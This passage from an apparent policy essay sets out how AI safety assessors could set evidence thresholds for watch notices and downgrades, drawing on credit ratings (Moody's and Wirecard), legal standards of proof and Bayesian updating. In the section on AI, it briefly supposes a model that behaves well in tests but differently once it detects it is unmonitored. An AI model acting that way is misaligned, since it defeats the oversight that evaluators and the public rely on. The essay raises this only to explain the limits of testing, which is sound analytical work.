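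Keeping ratings stable makes them somewhat less accurate. Researchers often measure accuracy with a ratio that is 0% if ratings are no better than chance at ranking borrowers by their risk of default, and 100% if the ranking is perfect. Over a one-year horizon, Altman and Rijken found that the agency's method reduced this ratio by 8 percentage points. Its analysts' better information recovered 2 of them, leaving the agency 6 points behind a model that anyone could build from public data. Over six years, the agency was about 1 point ahead, which is within the margin of error. Stability therefore meant less accurate ratings for investors who planned to hold a bond for a year, but little or no loss of accuracy for those with a long horizon.

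Two of Moody's own researchers, Cantor and Mann (2006), reached a more favourable conclusion in *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*. They compared Moody's ratings of 2,820 companies from 1999 to 2005, including 299 defaults, with ratings derived mainly from share prices. The price-based ratings were more accurate over one year, at 84.6% against slightly more than 80%, but they changed 18 times as often. About 78% of Moody's ratings stayed the same over a year, compared with 14% of the price-based ones.

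Cantor and Mann then made the price-based ratings steadier by changing them only when the gap between the old rating and the new evidence was large enough. They had to set the threshold at five notches to make these ratings about as stable as Moody's, and at that threshold the ratings were slightly less accurate than Moody's. They also tried requiring the gap to persist, but for any given level of accuracy, this produced less stable ratings than a rule based only on the gap's size. Share prices may behave differently from allegations, but the finding undercuts the idea that time alone makes evidence better.

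Moving slowly also makes sudden large cuts more likely. Kiff, Kisser and Schumacher, in *Rating Through-the-Cycle*, found that through-the-cycle ratings are more stable at first but prone to "cliff effects", in which a long-delayed change arrives all at once. These ratings also predict defaults less well. Wirecard's six-notch cut looks like an example of a cliff effect, although false information caused at least part of it.

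### Agencies paid by investors

If charging borrowers makes the large agencies slow to deliver bad news, agencies that charge investors should be faster.

William Beaver, Catherine Shakespeare and Mark Soliman tested this by comparing Moody's with Egan-Jones, a smaller agency paid by investors. They checked how closely each agency's ratings followed share and bond prices, and which agency changed its ratings first. Egan-Jones followed prices more closely and was well ahead of Moody's on good news, but Moody's was better at reflecting bad news and predicting default, according to Stanford GSB's *The Bond-Rating System Isn't Broken*. This is hard to reconcile with the simple story that borrowers pay Moody's to overlook bad news.

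The comparison can't isolate the effect of payment, because the two agencies also had different customers. At the time, US regulators recognised Moody's but not Egan-Jones, so Moody's ratings appeared in many more rules and contracts. That alone gave it a reason to move cautiously.

Later research suggests that agencies can become faster without changing who pays them. Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), in *An empirical analysis of changes in credit rating properties*, studied how the agencies responded to regulatory pressure and investor criticism in the 2000s. The agencies' ratings became timelier, more accurate and less volatile. If the agencies had already been making the best possible trade-off between accuracy and stability, they could not have improved both at once. Cheng and Neamtiu took the improvement as support for the charge that the agencies had not been trying hard enough. Berwart, Guidolin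 and Milidonis (2019), in *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, found that the lead of investor-paid agencies over issuer-paid ones weakened after 2002. From then on, rating changes by each type of agency helped predict changes by the other.

### The case for waiting

The agencies' main defence is that investors want ratings to be stable. Many bond funds must sell a bond that falls below investment grade. If the agency reverses the downgrade a month later, the fund has sold cheaply and may have to buy the bond back at a higher price. Some loan contracts also raise the interest rate or demand collateral when a rating falls. Cantor and Mann therefore argue that ratings should change only when the agency expects the change to last.

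It is less clear how many investors agree. In January 2002, soon after Enron's collapse, Moody's proposed reacting faster. After more than 35 meetings with investors, borrowers, regulators and others, it dropped the idea and announced that it would continue "to produce stable long-term ratings" (Fons, Cantor and Mahoney, 2002). But Altman and Rijken cite surveys in which most investors called the agencies too slow. In one, 70% of investors wanted ratings to reflect recent changes in default risk even if those changes were likely to reverse within a year. Moody's and the surveyors may have asked different people. A fund manager who has to sell after a downgrade has more reason to fear a reversal than an investor deciding whether to buy, and borrowers, whom Moody's also consulted, prefer not to be downgraded.

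A downgrade can also cause the failure it predicts. Suppose a company has to repay €100 million next month. It has €60 million in cash and can borrow the rest only while it is rated investment grade. The company repays if the rating agency keeps that rating, but if the agency cuts it, lenders refuse and the company defaults. Either rating would turn out to be correct, so the agency's record of predictions can't show which one it should have chosen. Cantor and Mann accept that a downgrade can lead to default "in extreme cases". Soliman makes the same point in defence of Moody's, which he says has often given troubled companies a chance to recover.

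This argument makes a cautious agency very hard to criticise. If the company recovers, the agency was right to wait, and if it fails, an earlier downgrade might only have made it fail sooner. The argument is strongest for a company that is basically sound but short of cash, and weaker when the question is whether the company has been telling the truth.

Instead of downgrading a company or saying nothing, a rating agency can issue a watch notice, and the evidence suggests that these notices convey a lot of information. Cantor and Mann report that, between 1996 and 2003, companies on review for a downgrade defaulted about as often as companies rated two notches lower, and those with a negative outlook about as often as companies rated one notch lower. Investors who adjusted the ratings accordingly got noticeably better predictions, though the adjusted ratings were modestly less stable.

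By that rule of thumb, an investor who saw Moody's put Wirecard on review on June 2 should have treated its Baa3 as a Ba2, which is junk. A Ba2 was still four notches above the rating Wirecard received 17 days later, but the review was a substantial warning. Moody's could have given the same warning in October 2019, when the company hired KPMG to investigate its accounts.

### Whether the defence fits Wirecard

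Concern for stability does not explain the rating Moody's gave Wirecard in August 2019. Moody's had no earlier rating of the company to keep stable or reverse, and no fund had to sell because of one. It could have assigned a lower rating, added a negative outlook, or declined to rate the company until someone had examined the partner business. An assessor grading a company for the first time has the same freedom and should use it, because any later correction will count as a downgrade.

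An early downgrade would not have ruined a healthy business either. Wirecard might have failed sooner, but the €1.9 billion would have been missing whatever the company's rating. Lenders eventually gained the right to call in their loans because Wirecard had no audited accounts. Chanjaroen reports that the company warned it could lose up to €2 billion of loans if it did not publish the accounts by June 19.

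Delay, however, gave Wirecard time to borrow. It issued a €900 million convertible bond in the last quarter of 2019. According to Moody's, its banks had lent it €800 million under a €1.75 billion credit line by that December. According to Chanjaroen's sources, they had lent about 90% of the line by June 2020, which suggests roughly another €775 million in about six months. A downgrade might not have prevented this lending, since the banks had already committed the money, but it would have given anyone considering a new loan to Wirecard a clearer warning.

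Moody's knew none of this in 2019, and judging its decision only by the outcome would be unfair. If the allegations had been false, a cut to junk could have badly damaged a profitable company with more than 5,600 employees. That risk was a good reason not to cut the rating to B3 in October 2019, but a much weaker reason not to announce a review. By announcing one, Moody's could have alerted investors to the doubt without accusing the company of fraud.

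The case for waiting is weaker for AI safety assessors than for credit rating agencies. Lowering a borrower's rating can make the borrower more likely to default, but lowering an AI company's safety grade does not make its model more dangerous. The company may lose customers, and it may stop cooperating, which would leave the assessor knowing less. Few contracts or regulations yet depend on an AI safety grade, so reversing a downgrade is also less disruptive. Reversals would still damage an assessor's credibility, particularly if it had announced the original downgrade with great confidence.

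### Which causes of delay a different standard could cure

Some of the delay in ratings comes from an agency's policy on when and how far to move a rating. The agency may already accept that a borrower has weakened, but wait for the change to reach 1.8 notches or make only 70% of the warranted cut. It could end this delay by changing that policy, without changing how much evidence it requires.

A high bar of proof did contribute to the delay at Wirecard. Moody's said in June 2020 that the rating might fall if KPMG's final report or the audited accounts identified serious irregularities, or if governance did not improve. By then KPMG had tried for six months to verify most of the group's profit and failed. A rule requiring a review when the company could not prove its figures, and not only when critics could disprove them, would have led to one by the end of April at the latest. A different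 evidentiary standard could address this cause of late downgrades more directly than the others.

The problem was worse for the German authorities. BaFin and FREP had a legal duty to notify prosecutors if an examination made them suspect a crime. ESMA found that both considered this a high threshold and may have lacked the powers to obtain the information needed to meet it. They needed evidence to bring in the prosecutors, who were best able to get it. BaFin could take over FREP's examination only if it had "substantial doubts" about it, but FREP did not give BaFin enough detail to judge. On May 14, 2020, six weeks before the insolvency, BaFin still had no such doubts.

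Moody's was waiting for the auditor, FREP had decided to wait for KPMG, and KPMG was waiting for documents from Wirecard, so Wirecard could delay all three by handing them over late. An assessor can guard against this by setting its own deadline and deciding in advance what it will do if the deadline passes without an answer.

Dependence on the company's information is harder to fix. Moody's states that it "is not an auditor" and can't verify everything it receives. No evidentiary standard would have given it access to a bank account in Manila, but Moody's could have refused to count cash as a strength until someone had seen the bank statements. After KPMG reported that there were no statements for about €1 billion, that rule would have stopped Moody's from describing Wirecard's liquidity as strong on June 4. It would not have shown whether the money existed. Similarly, an AI assessor that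 has never seen a company's test logs can refuse to give credit for the tests, but it needs better access to find out what they showed.

Critics' most common explanation is that issuers pay for their own ratings, and it has some support. Moody's disclosed that Wirecard's rating was solicited, so the usual conflict of interest probably applied. Jess Cornaggia and colleagues examined all of Moody's ratings of one broad class of bonds from 1980 to 2010 and linked the ratings' performance to the revenue the agency earned, according to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*. *Is there a relationship benefit in credit ratings* (2011) found that companies get better ratings the longer they have been an agency's client. Its evidence pointed to clients learning to game the ratings and agencies having an incentive to please them, rather than to long-standing clients being safer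 borrowers.

None of this shows that money influenced the Wirecard rating. Moody's had rated the company for only ten months, so a long and comfortable relationship can't be the reason. The studies by Cheng and Neamtiu and by Berwart and colleagues also suggest that payment isn't the whole explanation, since the large agencies sped up while borrowers were still paying them. Partnoy argues instead that ratings are valuable mainly because laws and regulations require them, so an agency can publish uninformative ratings and still make large profits. *An empirical analysis of changes in credit rating properties* fits this account, because it found that agencies improve their analysis when regulation or damage to their reputation threatens their market power.

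A written standard of proof would not remove either incentive, since the assessor still judges whether the evidence meets it. But if the assessor publishes the standard beforehand and records what it knew on each date, outsiders can check whether it followed its own rule. They could also see if it repeatedly judged evidence against paying clients to fall just short of the standard.

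## Setting the level of proof for each action

An assessor that publishes its standard of proof needs a separate standard for each action, because a mistaken watch notice and a mistaken downgrade do different amounts of damage. Assessors can use decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, to calculate how likely a problem must be before they act, based on the harm from acting when there is no problem and the harm from failing to act when there is one.

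### From the costs of error to a threshold

Call the probability that a claim is true p. Let A be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed harm. An assessor that acts is wrong only if the claim is untrue, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × A. An assessor that doesn't act is wrong only if the claim is true, so its expected cost is p × M. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × A < p × M

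Multiplying out the left side and collecting the terms in p gives A < p × (A + M). The assessor should therefore act when

p > A / (A + M)

Only the ratio of A to M matters, so any unit will do.

For a watch notice, suppose a missed harm is nine times as bad as a false alarm. A mistaken notice does limited damage because the assessor can lift it, while silence leaves customers and the public with no warning. The threshold is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

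For a downgrade, suppose that a false alarm does three times as much damage as a missed harm. A mistaken downgrade does more damage than a mistaken notice, and leaving the old grade in place does less damage once a notice has warned readers not to rely on it. The threshold is then 3 / (3 + 1), or 75%.

M is low for a downgrade only if a notice comes first. An assessor that had to downgrade without first publishing a notice would weigh a false alarm at 4 and a missed harm at 10. Its threshold would fall to 4/14, or about 29%, and it would lower many grades over claims that turned out to be false. An index that publishes nothing between its fixed editions is roughly in this position.

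These costs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones, but rough estimates can still be useful. If a mistaken downgrade costs between two and five times as much as a missed one, the threshold lies between 67% and 83%. That range rules out both downgrading at a 50% probability and demanding near-certainty.

A single standard for every action would be badly wrong for at least one of them. If the assessor required 75% for everything, it would stay silent about a claim it thought 40% likely. The expected loss would be 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for issuing a notice. If it required 10% for everything, it would downgrade over a claim it thought 20% likely. The expected loss would be 2.4, compared with 0.2 for leaving the grade alone. Requiring 50% for everything would produce smaller versions of both mistakes.

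People often vary their standards this way. In *Multistage Adjudication*, Kaplow (2013) observes that a flu shot makes sense even if the chance of falling ill without it is only 10%, whereas nobody would call off a trip to a best friend's wedding unless the wedding had almost certainly been cancelled.

The legal scholar John Kaplan proposed this formula for trials in 1968. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* gives his version as P > 1 / (1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the disutility of acquitting a guilty person and Di that of convicting an innocent one. The two formulas are the same, with M in place of Dg and A in place of Di. Medicine has its own version. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) write that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is higher than 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net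 benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one.

In the medical version, B is the difference that treatment makes, so a disease's deadliness is no reason to prescribe a drug that can't slow it. Likewise, M should include only the harm that the assessor's action would prevent.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and once in the costs. Doctors can do this when they define a disease by the event they are trying to prevent. An assessor can avoid this by stating each claim as a fact about the company, such as "the company skipped a test it had promised to run". Staff who find that claim more believable because the consequences would be terrible have counted the severity in both p and M.

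### When to wait for an inquiry

An assessor can also look for more evidence before acting on a claim or dismissing it. In the simplest case, an inquiry is free and always establishes the truth, but takes t days. If the claim is true, each day of delay causes a loss of h, so the expected loss from waiting is p × h × t. Waiting is the best choice when this is less than both p × M, the expected loss from dismissing the claim now, and (1 − p) × A, the expected loss from acting on it now.

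Suppose the losses are the same as before (1 for wrongly dismissing a claim and 3 for wrongly downgrading), the claim is 80% likely to be true, and each day of delay adds a loss of 0.01 if it is true. The expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from dismissing the claim and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 from downgrading at once. Waiting adds an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 a day, which reaches 0.6 on day 75. The 75% threshold is the right rule on its own only when no more evidence is coming, so the assessor should hold off if the inquiry will take less than 75 days, even though 80% is above the threshold.

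The daily loss is small here because a watch notice has already warned readers. Before the notice, readers have no warning, so each day of delay causes a larger loss. The table uses assumed losses of 0.1 a day for delaying a notice and 0.01 a day for delaying a downgrade.

| Probability that the claim is true | Longest worthwhile wait before a watch notice | Longest worthwhile wait before a downgrade |
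|---|---|---|
| 30% | 23 days | 100 days |
| 50% | 10 days | 100 days |
| 80% | 2 days | 75 days |
| 90% | 1 day | 33 days |
| 95% | Less than a day | 15 days |

At 80%, the assessor should publish a notice within about two days but can spend more than two months on the grade. Two days is enough time to show the company the claim and let it respond, since Fitch gives issuers only 24 hours to point out errors.

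Many inquiries are inconclusive. Suppose an inquiry has a 50% chance of establishing the truth and otherwise gives the assessor no new information. For a claim already above the threshold, the inquiry saves half as much on average, and the limit at 80% falls from 75 days to 37.

Other inquiries shift the probability without settling it. Suppose an inquiry would find incriminating evidence 60% of the time if the claim is true and 10% of the time if it is untrue. For a claim that starts at 80%, finding such evidence raises the probability to 96%, and finding none lowers it to 64%. The assessor would downgrade at 96% but not at 64%, so the inquiry is useful. Leaving aside losses from delay, it reduces the expected loss due to error from 0.6 to 0.38, whereas a conclusive inquiry would reduce it to zero. But for a claim that starts at 95%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 89%. The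 assessor would downgrade whatever the inquiry found, so it has no reason to wait.

Doctors judge medical tests the same way. In an example published by the National Academies Press, an abnormal exercise test puts the probability of disease at 98%, and a normal one puts it at 76%. If the doctor would treat the patient at 76%, the result can't change the decision.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, used this idea to divide probabilities into three zones. A doctor should withhold treatment in the lowest zone, test in the middle one, and treat without testing in the highest. With the 60%-and-10% inquiry, the middle zone for a downgrade runs from 33% to 87% before accounting for delay, which narrows it. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that the model allows only yes-or-no test results and so leads to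 too little testing. Inquiries into companies also tend to produce answers of varying strength, so an assessor near the edge of the middle zone should probably investigate.

A company can exploit the waiting formula by causing delays. The formula counts only future losses, so an assessor that decides on day 75 to wait another ten days may reach the same answer on day 85. The assessor should therefore keep to the limit it calculated when the inquiry opened, or it may keep waiting as Moody's did over Wirecard.

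### How courts set their standards

Courts also require stronger proof for more drastic actions. US police can make a brief investigative stop on reasonable suspicion. According to the Supreme Court's decision in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), this takes more than a hunch but considerably less than showing that wrongdoing is more likely than not. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the claim is more likely true than false. More serious civil decisions may require clear and convincing evidence, and criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

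Judges rarely attach numbers to these standards, but scholars do. The probabilities in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, and the last column shows the losses that would justify them under the threshold formula.

| Standard | Typical use | Approximate probability | Cost of a false alarm relative to a missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | A brief police stop | No agreed figure, but well below 50% | Smaller |
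| Preponderance of the evidence | Most civil cases | Over 50% | Equal |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Committing someone to hospital against their will | 75% to 80% | Three to four times as large |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | Over 95% | At least 19 times as large |

By this comparison, a 75% threshold for a downgrade amounts to clear and convincing evidence, while a 10% threshold for a watch notice is closer to reasonable suspicion. Assessors cannot imprison anyone, so probably none of their actions should require proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

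The nearest legal equivalent of a watch notice is a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge issues before trial. In 1985 a small manufacturer of surgical staplers cut off its US distributor, which was holding at least $10 million of unsold stock. The distributor won an order that kept the contract in force until trial. On appeal, Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge acting on an incomplete record should minimise the expected harm from a mistake. The judge should grant the injunction only if P × Hp is greater than (1 − P) × Hd. P is the plaintiff's chance of winning at trial, Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the injunction is wrongly denied, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if it is wrongly granted.

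This is the threshold formula, except that it counts only irreparable harm. An assessor could likewise give less weight to harm that a prompt correction would undo. Posner presented the formula as an aid to analysis rather than a new legal standard, and acknowledged that judges usually can't quantify its terms.

Critics think even this goes too far. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe argued that enthusiasts had greatly exaggerated the usefulness of mathematics in legal proof, and that its use conflicts with other values that trials should protect. For an assessor, the practical danger is false precision, because a figure like 76% looks like a measurement even when it is a guess. Ranges help, because a committee that puts a claim between 60% and 85% knows the claim hasn't clearly reached the downgrade threshold and that it should keep investigating.

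Ligertwood objected in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976) that the formula can also be unfair. A man on trial for burglary after a spate of burglaries might have a criminal record, no job and no family to support. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. If he is innocent, a jury might think that convicting him would do him relatively little harm. The formula would then allow the jury to convict him on weak evidence. The law forbids this because it applies the same standard to every defendant.

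An assessor that recalculated A and M for each company would create the same unfairness. A false alarm does less harm to a company with a poor reputation, so the assessor would downgrade that company on weaker evidence than it would require for a respected rival. The assessor can avoid this by setting A and M once for each action and type of claim, and using those values for every company.

Australian civil courts let the standard vary with the case. Ligertwood quotes *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a divorce case about alleged adultery, in which Justice Dixon said that proof should take account of the seriousness of the allegation, its inherent unlikelihood and the gravity of the consequences. In the formula, unlikelihood affects p and the consequences affect A and M, so an assessor should assess them separately.

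Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, makes the more basic criticism that the formula treats the company's conduct as settled and addresses only whether the claim about it is true. A standard of proof also influences future behaviour. A lower standard deters more harmful acts but also discourages harmless and useful ones, which Kaplow calls chilling. When a standard is meant to influence behaviour, the best one depends on the size of these two effects and may be far above or below the usual legal standards.

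Kaplow finds that the formula fits much better for decisions about what to allow in future, such as licences and drug approvals. The size of the possible harm still matters, so an examiner should be surer of a driver's safety before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence. A safety grade is mainly a guide to the future, since customers use it to decide whether to rely on a company. But companies also change their behaviour to protect their grades, so an assessor should check which behaviour its thresholds reward.

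### Whether the bar should be low, high or graded

People who favour a low bar can point to how severe the harm could be. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths would be permanent, whereas an assessor can restore a wrongly lowered grade in a day. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is justified once the probability of harm exceeds 1%. Most people accept this reasoning when the stakes are high enough. MIT's notes on Kaplan give the example of hiring a teacher who may have abused children, and few schools would require the allegation to be more likely true than false before rejecting the applicant.

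However, M includes only the harm that an action would prevent. A school that rejects an applicant removes the danger to its pupils, but an assessor that lowers a grade leaves the model in use. Suppose a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm and a downgrade has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing it. M is then 1, and with A at 3 the threshold is still 75%. Now suppose a regulator could halt the model's release, and reporting to it has a 5% chance of preventing the disaster. M is then 50, and if a mistaken report causes 1 unit of harm, the threshold is about 2%. Severity is therefore a strong reason to tell a regulator early but a much weaker reason to downgrade early. Similarly, under US law, credit rating agencies must refer credible tips to the authorities but need not change a rating because of them.

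A 1% threshold for downgrades would also make grades useless. Almost any specific allegation is at least 1% likely to be true, so nearly every company would have a low grade nearly all the time.

Part of the case for a high bar is credibility. An assessor has no legal powers, so its warnings work only if people believe them, and every false alarm makes the next warning easier to ignore. With a 10% threshold, nine out of ten notices issued right at the threshold will concern untrue claims. If the probabilities of the claims that meet the threshold are spread evenly between 10% and 100%, 45% of all notices will be false alarms. If half the readers then stop paying attention, M falls from 9 to 4.5 and the threshold rises to 18%. An assessor that uses a low threshold for notices should explain publicly that it expects many of the claims to prove untrue.

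A low bar also makes it easier to smear a company, because a rival could trigger a notice with one plausible letter. And it can penalize companies for being open. When Anthropic disclosed the misuse of its coding tool, it gave its critics material that a more secretive company could have withheld. If disclosures like this lead to downgrades, companies will make fewer of them, an example of the chilling effect Kaplow describes.

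But a high bar also rewards secrecy, because an assessor that demanded strong proof before asking questions would be most lenient with the company that hid the most. In his 2013 article, Kaplow describes the same dilemma in US civil litigation. If it is too easy to bring a case, groundless suits impose heavy costs on blameless defendants. But if plaintiffs must have proof before a court will order the defendant to hand over documents, they can't get proof that is only in those documents. The Supreme Court responded by requiring enough facts to create a reasonable expectation that the documents will contain evidence of wrongdoing. Kaplow finds this test vague, but it would be a sensible one for opening an inquiry.

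Much of the disagreement disappears once the assessor sets a separate bar for each action. The arguments for a low bar are mostly about asking questions, telling regulators and warning the public, while the arguments for a high bar are mostly about downgrades. With a graded scale, the assessor responds to a weak claim with a small, reversible step and saves steps with serious consequences for stronger evidence. Courts have less room to do this. MIT's notes on Kaplan's approach list as a drawback that a court often can't hold someone partly liable in proportion to the evidence.

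An assessor can vary the procedure for each action as well as the level of proof. *Abbreviated Judgments and Asymmetries* examines rules that allow a quick decision in one direction only. For example, a grand jury can refuse to indict someone but can never convict them, and journals often reject papers without review but seldom accept them that way. In the paper's model, such rules can be best when one answer is more likely from the start or one kind of error is worse. An assessor could similarly let two staff members open an inquiry but require a full committee for a downgrade.

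One weakness of a graded scale is that readers may treat a watch notice as a downgrade. Investors have some reason to do so, given the default record of companies on review. If customers left as soon as a notice appeared, the loss from a false alarm might be 6 instead of 1, and the threshold for a notice would rise to 40%. The assessor can find out whether customers react this way only by watching what they do after its first few notices.

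More thresholds also give staff more chances to nudge an estimate to just below the line. One safeguard is to have them write down their estimates of p before they discuss what to do. These problems are easier to manage than the errors a single bar would guarantee.

Withdrawing an assessment doesn't fit neatly on the scale, because the decision depends on whether the assessor still has enough information to support its grade, not on whether an allegation is true.

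### Where AI safety differs from credit

Credit rating agencies can learn from their mistakes by seeing which borrowers default, but AI safety has no comparable event. If an assessor warns that a model is dangerous and nothing happens, the model may have been safe, or nobody may have tried to misuse it yet.

Better testing would help only partly. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, argues that governments are beginning to demand proof of properties that current methods were not designed to establish. It calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't justify inferring the claim from the test results. For instance, a model's good behaviour in a thousand tests is weak evidence that it would behave well if it detected that it wasn't being monitored.

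Even when the facts are clear, people may disagree about whether they amount to a failure, because often no rule specifies how much testing is too little. A loan contract, by comparison, defines a missed payment as a default. Brundage and colleagues note that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally require companies only to have some kind of policy.

An assessor can still check its judgement on narrower claims that get settled, such as whether a company published a promised report or ran a particular test. If it records its estimates, it can see whether the claims it rated 70% likely proved true about 70% of the time. A bad record would be a clear warning about its judgement, though a good record on these claims would not show that it was right about catastrophic risks.

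Researchers can check credit ratings against share and bond prices, but AI safety assessors mostly lack this kind of check too, because no market price tracks a model's safety. Even where investors can trade an AI company's shares, the price reflects what shareholders expect to earn or lose, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on other people.

AI companies also change faster than most borrowers. A bond may run for ten years, but a developer can replace a model within months and alter its safeguards overnight. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that evidence about AI must show that controls and monitoring remain effective over time, whereas conventional engineering evidence is often static. If an inquiry takes 75 days and the company replaces the model after 60, even a conclusive result will come too late for the old model's users.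 Inquiries are more likely to remain useful if they examine practices that carry over to the next model, such as who approves a release and whether the company runs the tests it promises.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons from aviation, proposes requiring the organisation that deploys a system to prove that its certification is still valid, rather than requiring the certifier to prove that it isn't. It also proposes specifying from the start what evidence is sufficient. This would save an assessor time, because a company that changed its model would have to supply new evidence or lose its certification. But the evidence would still come from the company, as it did at Wirecard, so the assessor would need some way to check it.

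## Weighing allegations and leaks

The thresholds for a watch notice or a downgrade apply to p, the probability that a claim is true. An assessor often has to estimate p from reports it can't yet check. It should first write down the exact claim, judge the source separately from the content, and trace each report to its origin. It can then look for independent support and ask what it would expect to see if the claim were false.

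### Recording and grading a claim

Headlines tend to merge several claims into one. On October 26, 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup, had got into some of Anthropic's internal systems. A reader could take the headline *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) to mean that someone had copied Anthropic's models. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) is closer to what Cathedral alleged. An assessor should log at least four claims here: that Cathedral's AI agents reached the systems, that they needed less than 12 hours, that they could read particular records, and that the weakness endangered national security. The first three are factual claims that could be true or false independently of each other, while the fourth is mostly a judgement.

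The log should include a dated copy of each report, because reports change. In February 2026, Fortune covered an accusation that OpenAI had broken a California law. Fortune changed the headline the same day to make clear that OpenAI disputed the accusation, and moved the company's denial higher in the story, according to an update to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

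Intelligence services have long graded reports with the Admiralty Code, also called the NATO system, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War. An analyst gives the source a letter and the content a number.

| Source | Meaning | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
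| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number on how well the content fits what else the analyst knows. A usually reliable source who reports something very implausible gets B5. An unsigned note from a stranger might get F2 if its details match what the assessor has already confirmed. F means only that the assessor has no record to go on, so it doesn't count against the source. Most people who report on an AI company will do so only once, so an assessor will use F more than any other letter and will have to rely mostly on the content.

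Analysts struggle to grade a source and its content separately. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes a US Army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports received a matching pair, such as A1 or C3, and 74% received B2. Some matching is reasonable, because reliable sources are right more often. But a grade shared by nearly three-quarters of reports conveys very little. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course disagreed with their school's answer about 15% of the time on the source and 49% on the content. A step-by-step flow chart didn't help them.

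Samet then asked 37 Army captains to turn the grades into probabilities. Each captain was fairly consistent from one session to the next, but they differed widely from each other, so one might consider a report likely while another gave it even odds. They gave the content grade much more weight than the source grade. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people with no such background in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*. Both groups gave the two grades about equal weight when judging whether information was accurate. The study also cast doubt on an earlier finding that people judge less consistently when the two grades conflict. That finding seems to have been a product of the scoring method.

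The code is therefore useful for making staff answer two questions separately, but it is a poor way to report their conclusions. Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, based on all the available information, including the source's record. An AI assessor needs that number anyway to compare with its thresholds. It should have at least three people estimate the number separately before they discuss it, because individual estimates vary so much.

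### How far a report should move the estimate

Suppose an assessor's records show that 100 of 1,000 past allegations of a certain kind proved true. A new allegation of that kind then starts with a 10% probability of being true. Suppose also that a newspaper story quoting a former employee appeared for 40% of the true allegations and 10% of the untrue ones, which is 40 true allegations and 90 untrue ones. If a story like this appears about the new allegation, the probability that the allegation is true rises to 40 out of 130, or about 31%.

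Suppose a second newspaper then publishes a story based on a different witness, who has no connection to the first. If this report is equally strong evidence, it would appear for 40% of the 40 true claims and 10% of the 90 untrue ones, leaving 16 true and 9 untrue. The probability that the claim is true rises to 16 out of 25, or 64%. But if the second newspaper only repeats the first, its story is just as likely to appear whether the claim is true or not, so the probability stays at 31% no matter how many newspapers repeat it.

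This is Bayesian updating, which is quicker to do with odds. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, an account of research at the CIA, gives the rule as R = P × L. P is the odds before the new evidence, R is the odds after it, and L is the likelihood ratio, meaning how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. One report with a ratio of 4 makes the odds 4 to 9, and a second with the same ratio makes them 16 to 9. A report that only repeats an earlier one has a ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

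The starting probability matters a lot, and a new assessor with no records will have to guess it. The table shows the result for three starting probabilities, using the same ratio of 4 for each report.

| Starting probability | After one report | After a second report that repeats the first | After a second, independent report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 17% | 46% |
| 10% | 31% | 31% | 64% |
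| 20% | 50% | 50% | 80% |

If staff can't agree on the starting point, they can calculate the result for the lowest and highest figures anyone defends. Here, two independent reports would justify a downgrade at a 75% threshold only for someone who started near the top of the range.

Many reports are neither fully independent nor pure repetition. Two former employees may have learned of a skipped test from the same meeting. The second account confirms that the meeting took place and that the first employee didn't invent the story, but if the speaker was mistaken, both witnesses are wrong. An assessor might give the second account a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, which would raise the probability from 31% to 40%.

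A company's denial can go into the same calculation. If companies deny 95% of untrue allegations and 80% of true ones, the ratio is 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84, and a flat denial lowers the estimate only from 31% to 27%. A denial that comes with a dated test log deserves more weight, because the log would be much harder to produce if the company had never run the test.

Staff usually notice when evidence fits a claim, but they are less likely to notice when it fits the opposite equally well. Suppose a company postpones a model, and a rumour spreads that the model failed a safety test. The delay fits the rumour, but companies postpone products for many reasons. If 60% of models that fail a test are late and 40% of other models are too, a delay is only 1.5 times as likely for a model that failed, and it should raise a 10% suspicion of failure to about 14%.

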